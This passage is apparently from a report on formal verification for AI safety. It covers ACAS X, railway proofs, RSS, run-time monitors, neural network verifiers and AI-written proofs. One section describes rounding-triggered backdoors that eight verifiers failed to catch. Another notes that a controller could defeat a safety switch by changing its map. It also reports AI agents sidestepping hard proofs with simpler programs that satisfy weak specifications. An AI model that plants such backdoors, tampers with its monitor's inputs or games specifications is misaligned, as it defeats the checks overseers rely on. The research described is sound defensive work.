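Many of the counterexamples were not dangerous, because ACAS X would have changed its advice in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a looser condition, which accepts advice if a later instruction can still keep the aircraft apart. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on what they assumed about pilots' delays and accelerations. In one, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. ACAS X tells the pilot to keep descending. The strongest descent it can order later is 2,500 feet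 per minute, which is too slow to stay below the intruder, whereas an immediate instruction to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

The comparison covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft are nearly always between those points, where ACAS X calculates its advice by interpolation. The advice in the middle of a cell can differ from the advice at every corner, so the proof of the safe regions does not extend to the advice that pilots receive. Jeannin and colleagues accordingly call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

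Cleaveland and colleagues later relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre in any way within set limits, and proved that the other pilot always has a response that avoids a near collision. In their models of vertical manoeuvres, the pilot may have to accelerate at the rate ACAS X normally expects plus the intruder's maximum. If each is a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the pilot may need half, twice the normal response. The intruder cannot manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally in any of the models.

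This theorem is more general than the earlier one about the intruder but weaker about the pilot. The earlier proof covers every way of following the advice within the stated limits, whereas the game proof shows only that a good response exists. A confused pilot could still choose a bad one. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the table, which creates further verification problems.)

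### Railways built to suit the model

Driverless metro lines avoid many of these difficulties because their builders also control the surroundings. When Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, its driverless trains used safety software developed with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract specification, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in steps until they have a program, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one.

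The B proofs cover the software, but the builders also made the proofs' assumptions about the outside world easier to satisfy. The trains run on a closed track without cars or cyclists, and platform doors keep passengers off it. If a proof assumes that nobody walks in front of a train, putting up a barrier is much easier than predicting where people will walk.

*APML* (2019) describes a proof, using a different method, about the software that controls the platform doors in another metro system. Two of the five properties it verified are that the platform doors are closed while the train is moving and that the train doors open only on the platform side. These guarantees hold only if the door sensor reports the doors' position correctly.

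Railways also give trains information that a car has to work out for itself. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010) explains that the European Train Control System, used on main lines, relies on data from trackside devices and radio. Such a system sends a train the position where its permitted stretch of track ends, so the train doesn't have to recognize that point in a camera image.

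The rule for stopping before that point is much the same as for the car. With made-up figures of a speed of 20 m/s, braking and acceleration of 1 m/s², and a decision every half second, condition C requires about 220 m. A railway can keep its trains that far apart, though such a gap would be impractical between cars in a city.

Verification can take place during a journey instead of covering the whole journey in advance. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) describes checking, while a train runs, whether its current instructions could let it pass its limit or hit the train ahead before the next instructions arrive. This is easier than proving every possible set of instructions safe, but the guarantee covers only a short period. The check must also finish in time for the train to act on the result, and the train must have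 a safe fallback if the check fails.

### What road rules assume about other drivers

Proofs about road vehicles have to assume something about how other road users behave, because nobody can keep pedestrians and badly driven cars off every road. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, states these assumptions explicitly. *Slow Down, Move Over* verifies the RSS rules for motion along a lane.

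When one car follows another, RSS makes the rear car responsible for avoiding a collision. Let v₁ be its speed, r its reaction time, A its maximum acceleration and b₁ the least braking it will apply afterwards. Let v₂ be the front car's speed and b₂ the hardest it can brake. The safe gap is

v₁r + Ar²/2 + (v₁ + Ar)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs if it accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the front car is already stationary, the formula gives the same distance as condition C, with r in place of e.

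For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and A is 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s², the safe gap is 40.4 m. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term nearly disappears and the rear car needs about 65 m. With a gap of 40.4 m, the rear car hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) despite obeying the rule, because the front car stopped faster than the rule assumes.

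A designer could make the gap 65 m, but other drivers would keep moving into it. Choosing b₂ is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept. RSS also has rules for oncoming cars, and these rules assume that both drivers brake. The assumptions are reasonable for most traffic, and they make it possible to judge who was at fault in a crash. But a car can be blameless under RSS and still be in a collision, so the guarantee is weaker than a passenger might suppose.

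### Monitors that check the assumptions

ModelPlex derives a run-time monitor from a hybrid system model. As *Slow Down, Move Over* explains, the monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from one measured state to a later one, such as from the speed and position a moment ago to those now. If so, the safety proof covers the later state.

A theorem prover does the difficult mathematics in advance by reducing the question to a formula about real numbers. The car's computer then only has to put in its measurements and check whether the formula is true. For a braking car, one part of the formula says that after t seconds the speed must have fallen by at least bt. If b is 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must have slowed to 19.2 m/s or less after a tenth of a second.

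On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the speed drops to just 19.6 m/s, and the monitor detects the failure almost at once. But if the controller waited until it had exactly the 25 m that the proof requires for braking, the car still hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor. To prevent the crash, the car has to detect the wet road earlier, perhaps by braking gently from time to time while the road ahead is clear. Even this tests only the stretch of road it has just driven over.

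Measurement errors slow detection further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, a deceleration calculated from two readings 0.1 s apart can be off by 2 m/s², so the monitor can't reliably tell 8 m/s² from 7. Taking the readings a full second apart reduces the possible error to 0.2 m/s², but on the wet road the car covers 18 of its 25 m in that time.

Some failures produce no discrepancy between the sensor data and the model. If the camera and radar both miss an obstacle, their data show an empty road, and the car's motion matches the model until it crashes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on an American research workshop, identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit on run-time monitoring. A separate sensor helps if it fails for different reasons, but fog can blind both a camera and a laser scanner.

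Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a vehicle must not only detect worse visibility or a less reliable sensor but also work out what the change means for safe operation. For the braking car, this is fairly simple, because a lower value of b gives a lower safe speed. It is much harder if the monitor reports only that a camera image looks unusual.

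Monitors can nevertheless apply a proof to a system too complicated to verify directly. Jeannin and colleagues suggest checking each piece of ACAS X advice against the safe regions before the pilot receives it, and replacing it if necessary. This would solve the problem of advice between the table's points, because the check would use the aircraft's estimated position. Safety would still depend on that estimate being accurate and on the pilot following the replacement advice.

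### A simple controller that takes over

The simplex arrangement combines a complex controller, a simple verified one and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it makes the machine faster or more comfortable. The switch hands over to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The backup controller in the guaranteed safe AI designs has the same role as the simple controller here.

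The braking proof already has this structure. The simple controller brakes, and the switch tests condition C. The proof relies on only two facts about whatever decides to accelerate: the acceleration never exceeds A, and C was true beforehand. As with the heater in the tank, an AI system, even a neural network with billions of parameters, could therefore make the decision, provided that the switch can always override it.

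This is probably the strongest argument that proofs about physical machines can be useful for advanced AI. The difficulty of the proof depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on how intelligent the controller is. However, the argument depends on the network being able to affect the world only through the commands that the switch checks. If the network can also change the map that the switch gets its distances from, the guarantee fails.

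The arrangement also applies Ammann's idea of relying on short guarantees that always leave a way back to safety. Jeannin and colleagues use the same idea for aeroplanes, though an aeroplane can't stop as a car can. ACAS X makes a decision every second, and it may give no advice if, a second later, it will still be able to give advice that is safe to follow indefinitely. "Indefinitely" applies only within the model, which leaves out the ground. The real system handles the ground separately, by adjusting the scores from its table.

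Switching to a fallback controller doesn't protect against errors in the model that both the switch and the fallback depend on. If the car's software assumes it can brake at 8 m/s² but ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the switch leaves about 27.5 m for a stop that needs at least 200 m. The complex controller might do better, because it could have learned to slow down when it sees ice. Switching to the fallback and braking in a bend could then cause a skid that the complex controller would have avoided. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only straight-line motion.

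The designer has to choose a fallback that works when things have already gone wrong, which is when the model used in the proof is most likely to be false. A car that stops in its lane avoids the obstacle ahead, but a lorry may hit it from behind. On a metro line, stopping is nearly always the safest response, but it can be the wrong one if a train catches fire in a tunnel. Operators generally try to keep a burning train moving to the next station, where passengers can get out.

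## Neural networks that perceive and steer

A verified switch can keep a car safe whatever its main controller does, provided that the switch receives the correct distance to the obstacle. In many self-driving cars and robots, a neural network estimates this distance from camera images, and sometimes a network also chooses the motor commands. A neural network is a long calculation in which layers of simple units, called neurons, add up weighted inputs and pass the results on. A training program adjusts the weights, or parameters, to fit examples, so there is no human design for a proof to follow. But once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can still prove properties of it.

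### What a proof about a network covers

The usual theorem is that for every input in a set X, the network's output stays in a set Y:

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

Suppose a tiny network takes a car's offset x from the centre of its lane, in metres, and produces the strength y of a steering correction. It has two neurons of the most common type, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

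y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron and adds the intervals. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method finds that y lies between 0 and 2, which neither proves nor disproves the specification. But y equals the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, because at most one neuron is above zero for any x. The interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

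The error gets worse in deeper networks. If the next layer computes the size of y − ½ in the same way, the true maximum falls to ½, but the interval method starts from the range 0 to 2 and again computes a maximum of 2. If each further layer halves the true range like this, the true maximum after ten layers is 1/512, while the computed maximum is still 2. The boxes around the turning square grew for much the same reason.

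One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x, so y is at most 1 either way. But the number of cases can double with each neuron. Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which is exact. The best current tools use straight-line bounds first, then split the problem into cases if those bounds are too loose.

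### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first method that could verify networks of a useful size. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace the large table of scores. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers about the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible instructions. One property they checked is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and getting closer.

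Splitting on every neuron would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and splits on a neuron only when it can't make progress otherwise. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

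Verification has progressed considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the properties and found inputs that violate the other 47. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on these and some larger networks.

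| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | The scores meet a rule for a given range of situations | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives a small change to the image | 127 proved and 33 disproved, out of 200 |
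| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to selected pixels, from one to all of them | 18 proved, out of 18 |

The results for VGG-16 show that a large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a proof. If the allowed change is small enough, most neurons stay on the same side of zero, so the tool has few cases to check separately. The transformers, which use the design behind today's language models, are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But nobody knows the right answers, and the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so even an unsound tool could get a perfect score.

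The models that now control robots are much larger. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenVLA-7B, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but has to multiply its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the bounds held in all 150 GPT-2 tests, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the factor is large enough.

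Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for a classifier trained this way, which labels 57 per cent of test images correctly. For only 35 per cent of the images could a verifier prove that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. Another network labels 84 per cent correctly, with 66 per cent proven for changes of up to 2/255. These figures are too low for a car that needs to recognize nearly every pedestrian.

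The verifiers themselves are part of the trusted base. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The count doesn't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Faulty counterexamples are less serious because anyone can check them by running the network. False proofs are harder to catch because the competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that a small independent checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

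Even a correct ACAS Xu proof covers only the network's advice at a single moment. To show that two aircraft stay apart, a tool must also compute reachable sets and pass each one through the network and then through the equations of motion. Some tools can do this for small controllers, but the sets can grow at both stages.

### No formal definition of a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so people can write down the situations they care about. But to prove that a network recognizes pedestrians in camera images, someone would have to define formally which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, lists this as one of the main challenges. People can recognize a pedestrian behind an umbrella or half hidden by a van, but nobody can write down the rule they use. If someone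 could, engineers might not need a network for the task. *Science of Safe AI* similarly says that semantic properties "typically do not have an analytical form".

Researchers usually prove something narrower instead. They choose a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. If each pixel value may differ by at most ε, the theorem is

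label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or go up or down by one brightness level, the theorem covers about 3³⁰⁷², or 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images. That is far more than anyone could test, but it almost certainly doesn't include a second photograph of the same pedestrian taken from one pace to the left.

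The guarantee is useful against an attacker who makes changes too small to notice. It is much less useful against rain, fog or a sticker on a road sign, and *Science of Safe AI* describes these as more practical dangers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition is closer to real conditions. In it, tools check whether a network that recognizes indoor objects gives the same label when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases. But the movements are tiny. For example, one is a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, a distance a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

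Results were worse for the competition's three networks that read German road signs, two of which label more than 95 per cent of test images correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 problems about small changes in brightness, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. The networks use an unusual design that restricts most weights to +1 or −1 to save energy, and the problems involve only nine photographs, so other networks may do better. Even so, high accuracy on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that a network withstands deliberate changes.

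Engineers also cannot simply use another AI model to judge what an image shows. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of thirteen detectors that judged from images whether a robot had completed a task. The best averaged 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such a model may help engineers find mistakes, but a theorem that defines success by the model's output would inherit its errors.

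### Contracts on error and models of the camera

Seshia and colleagues suggest starting with a safety requirement for the whole machine. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but it is much easier to require that the car stay a certain distance from people and then work out how accurate perception has to be. The resulting contract has two parts. The perception system must keep its error within a stated limit, and a proof shows that the controller is safe for every error within that limit.

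When the car in the braking proof is travelling at 20 m/s, it may accelerate only if it has at least 27.5 m of clear road. If the camera system may overestimate a distance by up to 10 per cent, the controller should require a reading of at least 27.5 × 1.1, or about 30.3 m. The true distance is then at least 27.5 m, and the original theorem applies regardless of how the network works or how large it is, as long as it never overestimates by more than 10 per cent.

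Chiao Hsieh and colleagues used this idea in 2022 for vehicles that follow lanes or crop rows by camera. They looked for a range of perception errors that the controller could provably tolerate, then measured how often the real vision system's errors fell within that range.

Testing can support a contract of this kind but not establish it for every image. If 3,000 independent tests produce no violation, the violation rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for the 300 dismantled machines. But consecutive video frames are far from independent. A network that misses a cyclist in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next, so errors can last long enough to cause a crash. A 10 per cent margin also doesn't help when the network fails to detect the cyclist, because there is then no distance to correct.

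Another partial answer is to include a model of the camera in the proof. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images from a few numbers, then verify the two networks together. In one competition problem, two of the numbers are an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a taxiway, and two more represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image the generator produces from a chosen range of these numbers. Several tools proved 59 of 60 claims that the steering network's output stays close to a simple linear formula, which is much easier to use in a proof about the aircraft's motion than the network itself.

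In a similar set of problems, a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from generated images. The best tools proved that the estimate stays within its limits in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12. These proofs cover a range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to what a driver cares about than a range of pixel values. But the image generator is a learned model that uses only four numbers to represent everything except the distance. If it never produces an image with mud on the lens or low sun behind the vehicle, the proofs don't cover those conditions.

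### The proved network and the one that runs

Most of these proofs treat a network as an exact calculation with real numbers, but computers round, so the result can depend on the precision and order of the operations. For example, the common 32-bit format can store 2²⁴ exactly but rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format, or in 32 bits if the computer subtracts before it adds the 1.

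Most large networks run on graphics processors, where the order of arithmetic operations can change with the hardware, the software and even the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025) proposes a way to check network computations despite such differences, and lists scheduling and the merging of several operations into one as further causes.

Two studies in 2021 exploited rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though they had been verified as safe. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused a verifier to give a wrong result through rounding errors in its arithmetic. Greater precision in the verifier would help with the second attack, but it would not solve the more basic problem that the network in the proof and the network in use are different functions.

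*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. It adds neurons that compute sums like the one above to a network that reads handwritten digits. The results of these sums depend on how the computer does its arithmetic, and in chosen conditions they trigger a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. One altered network was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor with the same software throughout, was 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed one.

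They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. A verifier that allowed for every way the network might run should have refused to certify any of the 100 test images. The results were as follows:

- All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depends on precision. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono all failed.
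- All ten caught the easiest backdoor that depends on the order of operations.
- A harder one got past MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the other four tools' success to luck.
- All ten missed the hardest one, although none of the tested computing environments triggered it.

The last result is less alarming than the others because it concerns an order of operations that is possible but nobody observed. The precision backdoor did work as designed. Such attacks require someone to build the network maliciously. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very slightly and matters only when two labels have nearly equal scores. But guaranteed safe AI is meant to work even if an untrusted system produced the network, so this kind of sabotage matters there.

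A verifier can account for rounding in a small controller if the computer always uses the same precision and order of operations. It follows the same steps and rounds its bounds outwards at each one. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval bounds are sound for the network as it actually runs. A car manufacturer could probably fix the precision and order on a small chip that does one job. This is harder for a large model on graphics processors, where, according to *TAO*, making every calculation reproducible slows the model substantially and takes substantial engineering effort. Another option is whole-number arithmetic with a known limit on rounding.

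The competition has had the same difficulty. Its organizers now run each claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that a result very close to the boundary might still differ elsewhere.

### Safety filters for robots

Nobody can verify a model like OpenVLA-7B as a whole, but engineers can put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter passes on the model's commands if they are safe and otherwise changes them only as much as needed to make them safe. This is close to the simplex arrangement, except that the filter can adjust a command slightly instead of switching to another controller.

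Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits only commands for which

h′ ≥ −kh,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. It follows that h never falls below h(0)e^(−kt), so if h is positive at the start it stays positive. A barrier certificate shows that a given controller is safe, whereas a control barrier function determines which commands are safe and leaves the choice among them to the AI model.

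Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 0.2 m from a person who is standing still. Let h be the distance minus 0.2 m, and let k be 2 per second. The hand may then approach at no more than kh, or 2h metres per second. At a distance of 1.2 m the speed limit is 2 m/s, and at 0.3 m it is 0.2 m/s. If the model outputs a speed of 0.5 m/s at 0.3 m, the filter cuts it to 0.2 m/s. The hand keeps slowing as it approaches and never reaches a distance of 0.2 m.

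This simple version assumes that the hand can change speed instantly, so a real filter also has to allow for braking. The filter must always have a permitted command available. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the hand's approach speed must be at most 2h − 1. This limit is negative whenever the person is closer than 0.7 m, so the hand has to back away. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command satisfies the condition. The designer has to show that the robot never gets into such a position, or accept a weaker requirement, such as that the robot stops before contact.

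The filter also depends on the estimated state. If the distance reading may be 5 cm too long, the hand can come within 15 cm of the person. A designer can correct this by using 0.25 m in the formula. But if the camera system misses the person and reports the wall 5 m away, the filter permits 9.6 m/s, which in practice allows any speed the arm can reach. The theorem about h is still correct, but h is then calculated from the distance to the wall instead of the distance to the person.

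Errors can also build up. Grover and colleagues list drift in position estimates, sensor calibration and clocks as a barrier to running robots for long periods. A 5 cm margin that was enough in the morning may be too small by evening. They also note that some controllers that generate whole trajectories update only once or twice a second, which is too slow for many tasks that need constant correction. A separate filter can run much faster, but only if it gets fresh sensor readings without waiting for the large model.

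Keeping a robot arm at a distance from people prevents only some kinds of harm. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, mention a robot that could start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven. The filter in the example would allow this because the arm never comes near anyone. A designer could add a rule against metal in microwaves, but the filter would then need to recognize metal, which raises the problem of specifying perception again.

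### From the simulator to the room

Real accidents are rare and expensive, so developers train and test robots largely in simulators. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and in reality. It can come from friction, lighting, motor delays or soft objects that deform in unexpected ways. Li and colleagues report that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the physical robot.

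He and colleagues think that proving a robot safe in every situation is impractical in complex surroundings. They note that methods such as control barrier functions need explicit assumptions about the environment, and propose instead proving that the overall failure rate is below a threshold, such as one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. This approach allows statistical methods and accepts that the robot will fail in some rare situations, but the result depends on how well the simulated situations match the real ones.

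A short calculation shows how closely they must match. Let p be the failure rate under the simulator's mix of situations and q the rate under the real mix. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any one set of situations. The situations in which the robot fails are such a set, so

q ≤ p + δ.

Suppose someone proves that a household robot fails in at most one simulated job in a million. If the simulator leaves out wet floors, and the real robot encounters a wet floor once in every 1,000 jobs, δ is at least 0.001. The bound on the real failure rate is then no better than about 1 in 1,000, however many simulated jobs the developers add. Even if they add wet floors, a claim of one failure in a million would need evidence that everything still missing from the simulator makes a difference of less than one in a million. A few thousand trials in real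 homes can't provide that evidence.

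## What more capable AI changes

A much more capable AI system might find a better way to show that a household robot is safe than running trials in real homes. The fourth limitation in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that such help will come too late. He accepts that AI will probably help people prove theorems, but argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in building models and writing specifications. Experts have already spent something like millions of hours on basic physics, biological modelling and brain mapping without producing the models that a safety proof would need. AI at the level of a human expert would be like adding more experts, and Dickson doubts that even several orders of magnitude more would be enough. Superintelligent AI might be enough, but it would come too late for some of the threats he worries about, which already exist.

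Omohundro was more hopeful than Dickson about the timing. In 2024 he reported that several specialists expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. He thought AI systems would then quickly and cheaply design software and hardware with safety proofs, which people can do today but rarely attempt because it takes so much work. The two forecasts are compatible, because Omohundro's is about how hard proofs are to produce and Dickson's is mainly about the assumptions they start from.

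### Cheap proofs

In 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that language models now also prove programs correct, and that testing them properly requires tasks they can't already solve. To create such tasks, its pipeline turned competitive programming problems into 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications. An AI prover must then prove or refute each specification, and Lean's kernel checks the result.

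*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), written by an employee of a German security company, is the most detailed account of AI-written verified software. General-purpose coding agents wrote cryptographic code, secure communication programs and the accompanying proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. A person chose between the agents' alternatives and reviewed the results, but wrote none of this code or its proofs. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, accepted 49,280 proof obligations, the small statements that together make up the theorems. Of these, 5,039 were for a component whose code a person had written.

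A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable program and proof for one encryption scheme, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. This is one-fortieth of the time, or about one-twentieth once Philipp includes review and preparing the agent's instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative only, since it rests on one case. Most of the proofs also establish much less than full correctness. For every communication program and every encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the main guarantee is that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory.

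Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications, and asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Ten were too hard for every agent, even with the code already written. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the hard projects needed a library of intermediate results that many proofs could share. Agents sometimes avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. This is sensible if the specification covers everything people care about, but a simpler program may be much slower.

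These 2026 results appeared as preprints. That matters less than usual for the proofs, because anyone with the files can rerun the checker. But rerunning it would not confirm the savings in Philipp's comparison or show that the agent's specifications were right. Philipp also did not separately audit the tests that the agent wrote.

Omohundro's forecast about proving has held up well, and his forecast about cheap verified systems has begun to come true for small and medium-sized software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favoured using AI to write verified software, but said it was no substitute for working on AI safety. He thought building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Cheaper proofs weaken that objection for a cryptographic library, but they do little for tasks such as tutoring or negotiation, because nobody has a specification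 to check them against.

### Specifications that verify and are still wrong

One fault in Philipp's project shows what proofs can miss, even when AI makes them easy to produce. In SSH, a standard way of logging in to distant computers, both ends derive secret keys by putting several values in a fixed order and scrambling them. The agent swapped two of the values. GNATprove accepted every proof obligation, because none of them concerned the order, and the opening exchange between the computers also worked. But the first encrypted message failed when the program was run with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If Philipp had tested the program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have made the same swap and the test would have passed.

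The other fault was in an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The smallest version passed both the proofs and its published test examples, and the mistake showed up only in the test examples for larger sizes.

A specification has to accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, but some specifications only do the first. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers a and b. Every correct program satisfies the specification "the result is at least a and at least b", but so does a program that returns |a| + |b|, so a verifier would accept that program too. Adding "the result is either a or b" excludes it.

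*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) checks AI-written specifications against deliberately incorrect programs as well as correct ones. A proof may fail only because the verifier couldn't find it, so the study also runs test cases to see whether the specification allows wrong behaviour. In the proposed method, the AI states what it expects based on the written requirement before it sees the code, which should make it less likely to copy the code's faults into the specification.

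*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written conditions on programs' outputs caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, though these included some that an established tool had missed. The experiment used models from the GPT-4 generation, which did much better than their predecessors, so current models probably catch more.

Writing a model of a whole system seems to be harder. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 openly available AI models on describing 26 systems in TLA+, a language for modelling software in which many things happen at once. With the most successful of four ways of prompting, 8.6 per cent of the 650 attempts passed a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach. About three times as many were grammatical. No attempts passed with the other three ways of prompting, partly because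 of problems such as missing files, so those results exaggerate the models' weakness. The study did not include the strongest commercial systems. A pass shows only that the description has the properties the checker was set to check, and a description of the wrong system can have them too.

An obvious way to reduce specification errors is to ask an AI several times and take the most common answer. If each of five specifications has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is only about 6 per cent. If all five make the same mistake together, the chance stays at 20 per cent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that AI models' errors are often correlated in this way. Its method has an AI write the specification separately in two formal languages and accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions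 equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, the method accepted a higher proportion of good specifications than three alternatives did. It cannot detect a misunderstanding that affects both versions, such as a requirement that the user forgot to mention.

Human review also misses errors. Ye and colleagues checked every specification in their benchmark by hand, then let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code violated it. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed. AI thus improved the specifications that proofs depend on. But this method only finds conflicts, so it cannot detect a specification that is merely too weak.

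### Better models still need the world

Dickson was probably too pessimistic about modelling. AI has already greatly improved predictions of protein shapes and the weather, without superintelligence. GraphCast, a neural network published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures of accuracy. It is a learned model rather than the complete set of symbolic rules that Dickson thinks a proof needs, but the designs for guaranteed safe AI also allow learned world models.

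A learned model can still be excellent on familiar cases and wrong on the ones that matter most for safety. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed this by training a weather model on records with the strongest tropical cyclones removed. The model could not forecast storms of that strength and predicted weaker ones instead. It did better when the records included strong storms from a different ocean, so it could apply some of what it had learned in one region to another, but only if it had seen similar storms.

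Many models can fit the same records but make different predictions outside them. Suppose engineers have records of a car stopping from speeds of up to 20 m/s. In one model, the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² from any speed. In another, they overheat above 30 m/s and slow it at only 4 m/s² until it drops below that speed. Both models fit the records equally well, but from 40 m/s the first gives a braking distance of 100 m and the second about 144 m. A theorem prover can derive a valid theorem from either model, and the engineers can find out which model is correct only by testing the brakes above 30 m/s.

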